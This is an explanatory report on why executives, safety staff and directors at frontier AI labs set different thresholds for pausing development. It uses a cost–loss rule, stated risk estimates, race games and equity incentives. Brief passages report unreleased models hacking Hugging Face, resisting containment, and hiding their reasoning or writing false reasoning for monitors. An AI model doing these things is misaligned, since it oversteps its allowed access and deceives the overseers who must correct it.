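# Divergent risk thresholds among executives, safety staff and boards in AI laboratories

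## What a risk threshold is and why colleagues can have different ones

A risk threshold is the probability of serious harm above which a person or group would choose to pause. For an AI company, pausing means stopping or delaying a model's training, its use inside the company, or its release to the public. The choice falls to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The harms include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems.

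People inside Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about when to pause. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders consider the problem fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

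Disputes about whether to pause are partly about how likely the models are to cause harm. But two colleagues can agree exactly on that likelihood and still disagree about pausing, because the decision also depends on the downsides of pausing, how bad the harm would be, and how much a pause would reduce the risk.

### The groups and the kinds of pause

Executives run the company and decide what it trains and sells. Safety staff test models for danger, work on making them safe or report on their risks. Directors sit on the board, which oversees the executives. At a few companies, another body chooses some or all of the directors. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial interest in the company, elect a majority of the board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company.

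Executives, safety staff and boards have different roles in a decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities, a group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. Top leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. There may therefore be several steps between an employee who runs the tests and the person who can order a stop.

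A pause can stop training, internal use or release, and OpenAI did some of each in 2026. In August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. After unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI restricted internal use. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided workload by workload what could resume. In September, OpenAI held back the release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain,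 the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Each kind of pause leaves some danger in place. Delaying a release doesn't stop a model from breaking out of a test environment, which is why the Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, similarly divides the company's safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Pauses also differ in how much money they cost companies. The simplest proposal in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory ideas from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, would make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. Training would stop, but existing products would keep earning money.

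### Official limits and personal thresholds

Safety regulators in other industries use the term "risk threshold" for a limit that an organisation sets in advance. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define it as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. They distinguish it from a capability threshold, which is a limit on what a model can do. Under a capability threshold, a company might require extra safeguards for a model that can give real help with building a biological weapon, without estimating the probability that somebody builds one.

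Companies accept some level of risk whether or not they set a limit. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a company that deploys a system could be accepting a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. In 2024 they found that frontier developers did not appear to have clear limits on such risks. At least one company has since made partial progress. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for several classes of risk, including cyber offence and loss of control. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a company still needs a limit to compare these estimates with.

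Whatever risk threshold the company writes down, each person in it also has their own, usually unspoken. One can work out this personal threshold from a few simpler judgements.

### The cost–loss rule

The method comes from weather forecasting. Suppose a town must decide whether to salt its roads tonight. Salting costs C, whether or not ice forms. If the town does not salt and ice forms, accidents cost it L. If the probability of ice is p, not salting costs p × L on average, so salting is cheaper when p is greater than C/L. This fraction is called the cost–loss ratio. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learning weather forecasts, traces the rule to work by Thompson in 1952.

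People who trust the same forecast should therefore often act differently. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a 10 percent chance of rain, where users with a cost–loss ratio below 10 percent take precautions and the others do not. In medicine, the threshold model of *How do physicians decide to treat* defines the threshold as the probability of disease at which a physician is indifferent between treating and not treating. This threshold depends on the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of doctors who may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because the disease kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

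Salt is assumed to work perfectly in this version of the rule, and a pause by one AI company does not. So the rule needs one more quantity: the pause effectiveness, e, which is the share of the risk that a pause would remove. The expected costs of the two options are then:

- Continue: p × L
- Pause: C + (1 − e) × p × L

The second line has two parts because the company pays for the pause and still bears whatever risk the pause leaves behind. Pausing is the cheaper option when

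C + (1 − e) × p × L < p × L

Subtracting (1 − e) × p × L from both sides leaves C < p × e × L: a pause pays when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Dividing by e × L gives the threshold:

p > C / (e × L)

If e is 1, this is the same as the town's rule. As e gets smaller, the threshold rises, and it passes 100 percent once C is larger than e × L. Someone whose threshold is above 100 percent would not pause even if they were certain of the harm.

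### A worked example

C and L can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both, because only their ratio matters. For example, three people in one company might all estimate the loss at 1,000 and the probability of harm at 5 percent.

| | Cost of pausing (C) | Share of risk removed (e) | Threshold, C/(e × L) | Expected harm prevented at p = 5% | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive A | 10 | 0.5 | 2% | 25 | Pause |
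| Executive B, who thinks rivals will fill the gap | 10 | 0.1 | 10% | 5 | Continue |
| Safety researcher | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 25 | Pause |

Executive B is no less worried than the other two, but continues because a pause would lose 10 and prevent an expected loss of 5. New evidence of danger would change B's mind only if it raised the probability above 10 percent, twice the current estimate. Evidence about rivals could change B's mind even if that estimate stayed the same. If B came to think that a pause would remove more than 20 percent of the risk, B's threshold would drop below 5 percent. Someone in this position can sincerely call for an industry-wide slowdown and still decline to pause alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a similar situation between two states competing to build superintelligence. Some of its thresholds for switching from racing to pausing hold only if the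 other state is pausing too.

Executive A and the researcher agree for now, but if further tests brought the probability down to 1 percent, A would resume and the researcher would not. They differ only in C. A lost quarter may matter less to a researcher than to the person responsible for the company's revenue, and pay and shareholdings can widen this difference.

### Four ways to disagree

Two people can therefore disagree about p, C, L or e. The familiar kind of disagreement is about p. If both have a 2 percent threshold, the one who puts the risk at 1 percent continues and the one who puts it at 5 percent pauses.

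C depends on how far ahead a person looks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that first puts its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path, some months late. In this scenario, the delay reduces the value of the company's services to customers by 13 percent over five years and by 100 percent over two. An executive with a two-year horizon and a director with a five-year one would therefore see very different losses from the same pause.

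L depends on whose losses a person counts. Koessler and colleagues separate business risks, such as lawsuits and reputational damage, from risks to society. If Executive A counted only the company's losses, and put them at 100 instead of 1,000, A's threshold would rise from 2 percent to 20 percent.

The value of e depends on what the company does while it waits, as well as on rivals. Gan uses a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom between state hazard, the danger in each month that a model of a given capability is in operation, and step hazard, the danger in each advance to a stronger model. A training pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but the existing models keep running. If the company later takes the same steps with no better safeguards, it has only postponed the step hazard and has added months of state hazard, so e is zero or negative. A pause lowers the total hazard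 only if somebody uses the time to make the later steps safer, and nobody has yet measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

The available figures for e come from scenarios, and they vary widely. In an illustrative example, the AI Futures Project supposes that development at full speed would carry a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. Strict risk limits could lower this to around 40 percent if the United States also had to stay ahead of China, which gives an e of a little under one half. Gan's scenario caps the delay but leaves out the rival's behaviour. In it, a long period of safety research before further development lowers the 75 percent to 8 percent, which gives an e of about 0.9.

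An observer therefore cannot infer someone's threshold from the probability they state. An executive who says that there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and carries on may be indifferent to the catastrophe, or may believe that a pause would barely change the odds. Executive B's decision to continue at 5 percent shows that B's threshold is above 5 percent, but not whether the reason is a high C, a low L or a low e. The employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is a complaint about C. Several also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which is a complaint about p or L. A better briefing might address the complaint about severity, but it would do little about the one about profits.

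### Risk per decision and risk over a decade

Some apparent disagreements over p arise because people have different periods in mind. Small risks add up when a company takes them repeatedly. Gan converts a hazard of 1 percent a month to about 11 percent over a year and about 70 percent over ten years.

Suppose an executive approves twenty launches over a decade, each with an independent risk of just under 2 percent of causing a particular harm. The chance that at least one launch causes the harm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. An executive who says "under 2 percent" per launch and a researcher who says "one in three" over the decade may therefore hold the same belief.

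Official risk limits in other industries have a stated unit. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The AI Futures Project suggests capping existential risk at 1 percent per company per month. It bases this figure on the 40 percent total in its example, shared among three companies, and concedes that the cap is enormously high by aviation standards.

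Every term in the formula has to use the same unit. If a researcher weighs the risk of the entire decade against the harm from a two-week delay, the delay will look worthwhile, even though it removes only a very small part of that risk. An executive can make the opposite mistake by approving each launch because its own risk is small and never adding up the risks.

### Whose threshold should count

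So far each person has used their own C and L. But executives, safety staff and directors all act on behalf of somebody else. This creates what economists call a principal–agent problem, which arises when someone who acts for you has different aims from yours and knows more than you do. The classic paper is Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), on managers who run companies that other people own. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a legal article that applies the theory to AI software, lists the usual remedies as incentive design, monitoring and enforcement. All of them are harder to use when the agent holds the information.

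A frontier developer has a chain of such relationships, and at each step the people with more authority have less information. Safety staff know what the tests found, executives know what the safety staff told them, and directors mostly know what the executives pass on.

The theory assumes that everyone knows who the principal is. In an ordinary company it is the shareholders. Some frontier developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' money against a stated public purpose, so the principal could be the investors, the mission or the public. The choice affects both L and C. Investors can lose no more money than they put in, so an executive who acts purely for them may use a small L and arrive at a high threshold. An executive who acts for the public has to use a larger L, because the public could lose far more, but also a larger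 C, because a pause would delay medicines, research and services. The resulting threshold is not necessarily lower.

Without a named principal, nobody can say whether an executive who continues at 5 percent has violated a duty or fulfilled it. The same is true of safety staff, who are also agents. An employee whose job is to prevent incidents, and who never has to answer for lost revenue, has a reason to set C too low. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, but they also want companies to start experimenting with their own.

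### The limits of the rule

The formula treats L as a known number, but there is no agreed figure for human extinction, and if L is large enough the threshold falls almost to zero. Anyone who accepts such an L and still wants to continue must believe that p is tiny, that a pause would remove almost none of the risk, or that pausing would itself have enormous downsides. People who take extinction seriously therefore tend to argue about p and e rather than about how bad the harm would be. Others reject the weighing itself. Koessler and colleagues note that some criteria for acceptable risk depend on whether the people exposed to it have consented. Under those criteria, no value of C makes up for a lack of consent.

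The rule also assumes a single choice between two options, with no chance to learn more in between. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (2024) sets out a more general model in which a person can pay for information over time and later reverse a decision at a cost. With the earlier figures, for example, Executive A has a threshold of 2 percent. If the risk is 1 percent, A continues under the simple rule, at an expected loss of 10. Suppose that this 1 percent reflects a one-in-ten chance that the model is of a dangerous type, which would cause the harm one time in ten, and that a short pause costing 1 would let testers find out whether it is. Nine times in ten, they clear the model and the company loses nothing more. Otherwise the company takes the full pause, which costs 10 and leaves an expected harm of 50. The expected loss with the short pause is 1 + 0.1 ×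 60, or 7. This is less than 10, so the short pause is worth taking even though the risk is below A's threshold.

Wanting more evidence can also be a reason to continue training. If the next stage is safe in itself and will reveal more about the model, and if stopping later is no worse than stopping now, an executive may do better to continue and decide later whether to stop. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest run while it carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations, to collect evidence about how the models behaved before committing itself.

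## What executives, safety staff and directors believe about the danger

Executives and safety staff at frontier developers have both said publicly that AI could end in catastrophe. Few have given a probability, and most of those estimates fall between 10 and 25 percent. The estimates don't divide neatly by role, and they cover different outcomes and time periods.

### Stated estimates

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has put the risk as high as 20 percent. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, known as alignment science, put it above 10 percent in September 2026. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind,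 said it was at least 10 percent and called that "ridiculously high". He said this in a video collected by the safety nonprofit Palisade Research, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

| Person | Role | Date | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not specified | 25% |
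| Elon Musk | Founder, xAI | Reported 2026 | Human extinction | Not specified | Up to 20% |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | Catastrophe from AI | Not specified | No figure |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | May 2023 | Human extinction | Not specified | No figure |
| Evan Hubinger | Safety staff, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
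| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | Human extinction | Not specified | At least 10% |
| Paul Christiano | Director, OpenAI | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | No figure |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director, OpenAI | May 2023 | Human extinction | Not specified | No figure |

Amodei's figure is the highest in the table, but it covers more than extinction, so he may be no more worried than Hubinger. Hubinger's is the only figure with both an exact outcome and a period. His 10 percent, spread evenly over the decade, comes to about 0.09 percent a month. The AI Futures Project suggested a cap of 1 percent per company per month, which would allow each company more than ten times that risk. The comparison is rough because the danger would presumably grow as models became stronger.

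Some estimates also depend on what people expect companies to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from AI isn't fixed, because developers and governments can change it. If an executive's estimate of 25 percent assumes that companies will slow down in time, the risk of pressing on at full speed is higher than 25 percent, and that higher risk is the one that belongs in the cost–loss rule.

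Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he had no number for the risk, but that it was definitely not zero and probably not negligible. Altman and D'Angelo both signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that made preventing extinction from AI a global priority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). Altman's views on policy have moved back and forth. In 2023 he asked the US Senate for federal licensing of AI, and in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. In July 2026 he told reporters of the "need to pace it as the models get more capable", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He might have changed his mind about the danger each time, or only about the drawbacks or benefits of regulation.

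Directors have said the least about the danger. The clearest statements come from Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board and safety committee on 9 September 2026. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control very soon. Christiano also expects humans to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without more robust alignment. This second statement is conditional, so someone who thinks that case is 20 percent likely, and loss of control 80 percent likely if it happens, would put the risk from that route at 16 percent.

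Christiano's career also shows that the groups overlap, since he worked as safety staff before becoming a director. Amodei and Altman are both directors and chief executives. At Google, the difference is between the laboratory and its parent company. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, while Google's leaders do not.

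### No survey compares the groups

To compare the beliefs of executives, safety staff and directors well, researchers would need to ask a representative sample of each group the same question about the same outcome over the same period, but no public survey has done this.

The best-known figures come from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts of machine-learning researchers, most of whom did not work at frontier developers. The typical respondent saw a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10 percent chance when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be the more probable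 of the two. The wording of a question can evidently double the answer, so a difference of that size between executives and safety staff would mean little unless both had answered the same question.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that safety researchers answered very differently from academics and engineers, though it did not sort people by their position inside a company. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports another survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People with quite different estimates of the danger can share that preference.

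The largest body of evidence from inside frontier AI companies is the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 employees asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. An early copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* had 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. The names include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so concern about speed extends beyond safety teams. But the signatories were self-selected and gave no probabilities. People who didn't sign might have disagreed about the danger, doubted that governments could help, or not seen the request.

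### One view of the danger and two decisions

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI. Coxon, who was not on the safety staff, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI only that July, according to TechSpot.

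He had a different complaint about each company, Nolan reports. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Under the cost–loss rule, that is a complaint about the probability or the size of the loss. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. This complaint is about pause effectiveness. Two months is a short time to judge a company, though other people at Anthropic soon confirmed part of what he said.

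Hubinger, who did not resign, replied the next day that Coxon was right and that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

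One explanation is that their jobs differ. A company becomes less able to make its models stronger when a pretraining researcher leaves, and less able to make them safer when its head of alignment science does. Two people with the same fears can therefore reach opposite conclusions about where they should work. But safety research can also help a company build and sell a stronger model sooner, which weakens the case for staying. Stanciuc notes that Coxon accepted that the safety work was real but considered it inadequate given the pressure on it. If Coxon is right, a safety researcher who stays achieves less than Hubinger hopes.

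Coxon also urged other researchers not to put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'". One resignation barely slows a company with thousands of employees, though a coordinated departure would slow it much more. Similarly, a pause by one company may barely slow the industry.

### Whether executives are out of touch

In November 2026 several employees told Mills that they considered their executives out of touch with the severity of the risks. Statements from September suggest otherwise. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear in private.

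The accounts may describe different people. Marks spoke of seniority in general, which includes research leaders who still work closely with models. They may also concern different dangers, since an executive can fear superintelligence and still underestimate the danger of the model the company trained last month. Mills's sources were talking about unreleased models, which they described as difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. They said some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, a reassuring test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, and an executive who sees only the result could easily trust it too much.

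None of this evidence is strong. Mills's sources are anonymous, and the article gives no count of how many shared the complaint about executives. Employees have good reasons to speak anonymously, but unhappy employees are more likely to speak. Marks gave his name but was offering a personal impression. The companies' replies dealt mainly with their willingness to accept delays. Anthropic's spokesperson gave the example of a recent model whose pretraining the company had delayed to allow for more security work.

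### The argument that a rival would go ahead anyway

Executives who continue developing frontier AI rarely deny the danger. Most argue that it would achieve little for one company to stop by itself. This argument predates most frontier developers. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so somebody other than Google should do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that year. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start a company that they thought would be more careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes a later statement by Anthropic about a pause by one laboratory: "it would change who the front-runner is".

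This argument often combines three different claims. The simplest is that a rival would soon build an equally dangerous model, so a pause removes almost none of the risk.

A stronger claim is that the rival would be less careful. Suppose the leader's next model carries a 5 percent risk and the rival's version would carry 8 percent. If the leader pauses and the rival takes its place, the risk rises by 3 percentage points, and pause effectiveness (the share of the risk that pausing removes) is −0.6. No estimate of the danger would then justify pausing alone. However, the claim relies on the leader's judgment of its own carefulness, and the founders of several competing companies have each judged themselves more careful than their rivals.

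Amodei makes the third claim, that a careful company can improve its rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He concedes that the leading company has the most influence and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into both the race for safety and the race for superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best safety practices are far from adequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei accepts.

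### When the argument makes itself true

Suppose that companies A and B each put the harm from a catastrophe at 1,000. If both continue, its probability is 20 percent. If only one of them continues, it is 15 percent, and if both pause, it is 5 percent. Pausing alone costs a company 60 in lost business, while pausing together costs each company 20. A's expected losses are:

| | B continues | B pauses |
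|---|---|---|
| A continues | 200 | 150 |
| A pauses | 150 + 60 = 210 | 50 + 20 = 70 |

A does slightly better by continuing if it expects B to continue, but much better by pausing if it expects B to pause. B faces the same choice. Each company may therefore continue only because it expects the other to, and both will then be proved right. Both lose 200 when they could have lost 70 by pausing.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to escape because A would continue even if it knew that B was going to pause. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the prize for being the only company still training is large enough. With a prize of 100, A's loss from continuing while B pauses falls from 150 to 50, which is less than the loss of 70 from pausing together. Companies in an assurance game need reliable information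 about each other, and in a prisoner's dilemma they also need someone to enforce the agreement.

Rivals may also respond to a pause. In the version without the prize, if B is certain to continue when A does but would follow A into a pause with probability q, A's expected loss from pausing is 70q + 210(1 − q). This is below the expected loss of 200 from continuing whenever q is greater than about 7 percent, so to justify continuing, A's executives have to be at least about 93 percent sure that B would go ahead if A paused. If pausing alone added 160 to A's loss instead of 60, A would need about a 46 percent chance that B would follow. The strength of the competitor argument therefore depends heavily on how much A loses by pausing if nobody joins.

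The argument is strongest when a rival is close behind, would not respond to a pause and takes fewer precautions. It is weaker when the pause is shorter than the company's lead, because the company can wait and still be ahead. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 and Anthropic's delay to pretraining show that companies do sometimes stop without waiting for others. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, told Reuters that the companies were "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem". He advised anyone doing something very dangerous to "just slow down".

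A company can also apply the argument so broadly that no evidence would ever make it stop, because there will probably always be some rival that might continue. Amodei does write that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", and he does not require that others stop too. But his condition is much harder to meet than the situation Hubinger described, because a company with no plan for aligning superintelligence can believe for years that a plan is possible.

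### Two proposals for shared limits

Amodei and Pachocki both want the industry to slow down, and have offered to take some steps toward that before anyone else agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous few months because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

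He had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models are much better subjects for research, in his view, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He still opposes a complete halt to training. His plan has three steps:

- **Outside evaluators.** Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
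- **Limits among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
- **Limits worldwide.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and work out how to verify them.

In November he added an outline for American legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and announced Anthropic's first steps towards following it voluntarily. Anthropic's stock market prospectus is more cautious about such steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as ruling out any pacing by Anthropic alone beyond the evaluators.

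In his first essay, *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had common safety standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. According to Nolan, OpenAI had also begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

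His proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki's second essay, is a common measure of progress. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities q₁ to q_N, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln qᵢ)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Pachocki argues that progress on this measure drives most other progress in AI, so companies could use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors see where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for a shared measure and accepts that publishing the figures had a real downside.

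Perplexity doesn't measure danger directly. Two models that predict text equally well can have very different safeguards, and reinforcement learning after pretraining can make one a much more capable agent. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text. Still, a shared measure and resident evaluators would give companies better information about their rivals, which they need to cooperate in an assurance game. If the companies are instead in a prisoner's dilemma, they will also need Amodei's legislation.

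Neither man has offered to slow down for long while rivals continue. OpenAI has promised to build a voluntary standards effort "with or without government support", but that effort also depends on other laboratories.

### Who joins safety teams and who founds companies

People choose their jobs partly because of what they already believe about AI. Safety teams attract people who consider the danger both serious and reducible, because someone who thinks the danger is negligible, or that disaster is certain whatever anybody does, has little reason to spend a career on preventing it.

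Founders are also selected for their beliefs. Someone who starts a frontier developer because of the risks has to believe that one more developer can make the world safer. Amodei describes having asked himself whether to work in the field at all. People who shared his fears but answered no are missing from any sample of executives. Those who remain are therefore unlikely to think that pausing alone is a good idea.

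Comparing the beliefs of executives and safety staff therefore can't prove whether power or money has changed anybody's mind. Anthropic recruits many people who care about safety into every kind of job, according to Amodei, so its engineers may worry more than safety staff elsewhere. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention safety practices to look like a good cultural fit. If so, some recruits are less concerned than they seem.

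Departures also make the average view inside the company more favourable, because employees who stop believing in its strategy are more likely to leave. The average shifts even if no one who stays changes their mind. To separate these selection effects from the influence of the job itself, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. For example, they could ask Christiano for a probability today and again after two years as a director.

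### The Challenger estimates

NASA's managers and engineers famously disagreed about the risk of flying the space shuttle. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

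NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of losing at least two would have been about 39 percent if the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, but about one in a million if it were the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Two losses are too few to estimate the risk precisely, and it could have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 percent per flight, but they are enough to reject the managers' figure.

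Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' confidence. They may have wanted to reassure the government to protect their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. He also criticised how they treated warning signs. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Once, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and managers called this a safety factor of three. Amodei warns against a similar mistake, arguing that companies should not dismiss the Hugging Face attack just because nobody was hurt.

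The shuttle comparison proves little about who is right about AI. The shuttle's engineers could estimate a failure rate from the record of earlier rockets and tests of individual parts, but no such record exists for superintelligent systems. People also remember Challenger because the engineers were right, and rarely tell stories about engineers who predicted disasters that never came. The pattern of opinion also differs, since NASA's managers put the danger a thousand times lower than their engineers did, while Amodei's stated figure is higher than Hubinger's minimum.

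The space shuttle's 135 flights settled whose estimate of its risk was closer, but the coming years may not do the same for AI. If the true chance of extinction within a decade is 10 percent, the decade will probably pass without it, and people who had put the risk near zero would then see the outcome they had predicted.

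## How pay and ownership change the cost of a pause

In the cost–loss rule, C is the cost of a pause to the person deciding, which includes the company's lost business. Most employees of frontier developers also own shares in their company or options to buy them, so a pause that lowers the share price makes them poorer. Anyone who gives weight to that loss, knowingly or not, has a higher threshold than they would on a fixed salary.

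Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the holdings of its 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, or an average of $44 million each. A few hundred early employees pull that average up. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, which suggests that a typical holding is about $10 million. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cost an employee with that holding $1 million.

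### Shares, vesting and the chance to sell

A company's share price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn. If a pause delays those earnings, every shareholder loses in proportion to their holding. The size of the fall is hard to predict, and the price could even rise if investors had been worried about an accident. Share prices also move a great deal in ordinary trading. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on their first day and were down to $85 the following afternoon, a loss of 12 percent without any pause.

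Employees usually come to own their shares gradually, as the shares "vest", and those who leave early forfeit the rest. Vesting therefore mainly raises the cost of resigning, or of a protest that might end in dismissal. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that employees had to stay six months before any stock vested and that he had stayed four (TechSpot's dates imply only two). He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, which might gain value if Anthropic alone paused and lose it if the whole industry did.

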